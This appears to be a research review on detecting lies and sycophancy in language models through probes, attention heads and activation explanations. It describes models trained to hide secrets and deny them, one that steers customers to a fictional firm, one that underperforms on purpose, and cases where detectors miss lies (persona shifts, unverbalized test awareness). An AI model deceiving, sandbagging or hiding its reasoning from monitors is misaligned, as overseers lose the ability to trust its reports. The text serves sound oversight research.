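*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) located the override in three models by adding a wrong hint from a "Board-Certified Physician" to multiple-choice questions. The hinted answer permanently overtook the correct one at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 29 in Qwen3-8B. In Gemma, hints from people with less authority never produced a crossover. The correct answer's probability collapsed at the crossover, but a rise in the hinted answer's logit alone could cause that.

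Pandey studied 12 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and ranked each model's attention heads by how much their outputs differed between correct and incorrect claims. One ranking used claims that a user made, and the other used plain statements. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings, with a median of 67%. Setting the shared heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts stayed at about 70%. These heads seem to help the model disagree with the user.

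The heads are less useful as a lie detector than the paper's title suggests. Pandey's "factual lying" test compares true and false statements, so a head on both lists may respond to any falsehood, whoever states it. When seven models were instructed to lie in a separate test, most showed less overlap. The evidence for an override also weakens with model size. In a logit-lens comparison of three models, the extra signal in the middle layers fell from 127% in Gemma-2-2B to zero in Llama-3.1-70B.

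Even when the correct answer is active in a model's early layers, it may not be detectable in the last one. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) trained a probe to read the correct answer from a model's last layer without social pressure. In one example, the correct answer was D, but social pressure made A overtake it at layer 17, and the probe then read A with 81% confidence. The probe had learned to read the answer the model was about to give, which is the correct one only when the model is honest.

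### How would we know that it lied?

To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as lies. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers mostly lack such examples for *strategic deception*, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome.

Much deceptive behavior needs no strategy. A stick insect fools predators with its body shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door to play in the garden may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner believes. Smith and colleagues group the dog and the opossum with a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. The sleeper agent in *Rift* probably belongs in this group too. It can produce the right answer when the trigger is absent, but that doesn't show that it retrieves that answer when the trigger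 is present.

Role-play causes a different problem. A model that says something false because the prompt asked it to stay in character may not be lying, just as an actor on stage isn't. In one test scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who has to reassure the president after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, which suggests that it was writing fiction. The same problem affects the story prompts in *Rift* and, less clearly, its bluffing game.

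A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, getting it to drop the claim was very hard. Gemini might have been sincere. Likewise, a model that answers "Rome" to a conflict prompt may have accepted the prompt's claim, at least for that conversation.

Detecting false statements instead of deceptive intent avoids some of these problems, but someone still has to establish what the model believes. If the model reasons in writing, that reasoning can help, but a detector trained only on lies with a written plan may learn to detect the plan instead of the lie.

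Smith and colleagues also question whether lies share anything that a detector could find. A chess program can often play the same kind of attack without having any part that represents it, because the program searches separately for each move. Lies could likewise arise from many different computations. The competition model assumes that they share at least one step, retrieving the truth, but a model trained to tell a lie might skip that step.

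### Results from larger models

Cooney and colleagues tried to build better examples. They trained versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to have a secret and deny it. In one version, the secret is that the user is a woman. The model uses feminine endings when the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, but when asked directly, it answers that it has no information about the user's gender. Its written reasoning includes the secret in both cases, which gives the researchers grounds for calling the denial a lie.

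They tested four detectors on these models and on 31 ordinary models (2 billion to 1 trillion parameters) that were told to lie. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly. Chance is 0.50. The figures for instructed lies come from the two Qwen models before the secret training.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
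|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Yes-or-no answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on trained lies. But Cooney and colleagues kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the secret, which favors this detector. On instructed lies, all four detectors worked better on more capable models.

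If training teaches a denial that doesn't retrieve the truth, the competition model predicts the fall on trained lies. But part of the fall comes from badly placed thresholds. The AUC of the probe on the answer, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell only from 0.91 to 0.75.

Spontaneous lies, which nobody asked the model to tell, may also be hard to detect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports overall AUCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for detectors on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Those high scores came mostly from instructed lies. For spontaneous lies, the AUC was between 0.53 and 0.72, and the detectors flagged only 9% of them in the smaller model and 2% in the larger.

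The best results so far come from *Telling FIBS* by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026). They trained probes on up to 152,980 conversations, about half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to think was false. Their strongest probes read many tokens and six layers at once. They tested the probes on models as large as Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3.

On politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely, the probes reached AUCs of at least 0.98 in every model but the smallest. The researchers also tested probes on seven of the secret-keeping models from Cooney and colleagues, plus a new one that steers business customers toward a fictional company named Bird Labs. Five of these eight models had AUCs between 0.90 and 0.997. The two with a secret about the user's gender had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.83.

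A much simpler method did about as well as the probe, with a median AUC of 0.913 compared with 0.908. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, then subtracted the logit for denying a lie from the logit for admitting one. Lying models still denied lying, but usually by a smaller margin than honest models. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a losing answer leaving a trace, and the trace is detectable from the final logits alone. Inhibition isn't needed to explain it, because lying could simply add some support for the admission "No, I didn't".

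The failures fit the prediction about lies told without retrieving the truth. The eighth model secretly does badly on math questions in English, and the probe's AUC for its denials was only 0.63. It rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behavior. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without the example, the model may not believe it has the secret.

The Bird Labs model shows the same thing more clearly. When it talked to business customers, the probe flagged 94% of its false denials and 2% of its honest ones. With users of the free version, for whom the model behaves normally, the probe flagged only 2% of its denials, even though the secret was in the parameters in both cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, one that "believes" it has no hidden goal. This would explain the low rate, since a probe can't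 detect a belief that isn't active.

False alarms remain a problem even at these rates. If one denial in a thousand were a lie, 10,000 denials would include 10 lies. The probe would catch about 9 of them and flag about 200 honest answers, so fewer than one alarm in twenty would be correct. These tests also don't show what happens when a model honestly follows a text that contradicts its memory. In one test, a hint changed the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, and the researchers counted the new answer as deceptive because it contradicted the model's earlier belief. They would have given the same label to a model that sincerely trusted the hint.

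### What developers use

Despite these problems, developers have reasons to look inside models. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the text may miss more of that reasoning.

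Anthropic's approach translates internal vectors into sentences instead of measuring conflict. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train two copies of a model together. One turns a vector into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards closer matches between the rebuilt vector and the original. Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output.

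A description could in principle separate cases that a conflict score can't. For example, two equally close contests might produce the descriptions "The article is newer than what I remember" and "the user must not find out." But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, so a fluent description may be wrong. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that it was becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.
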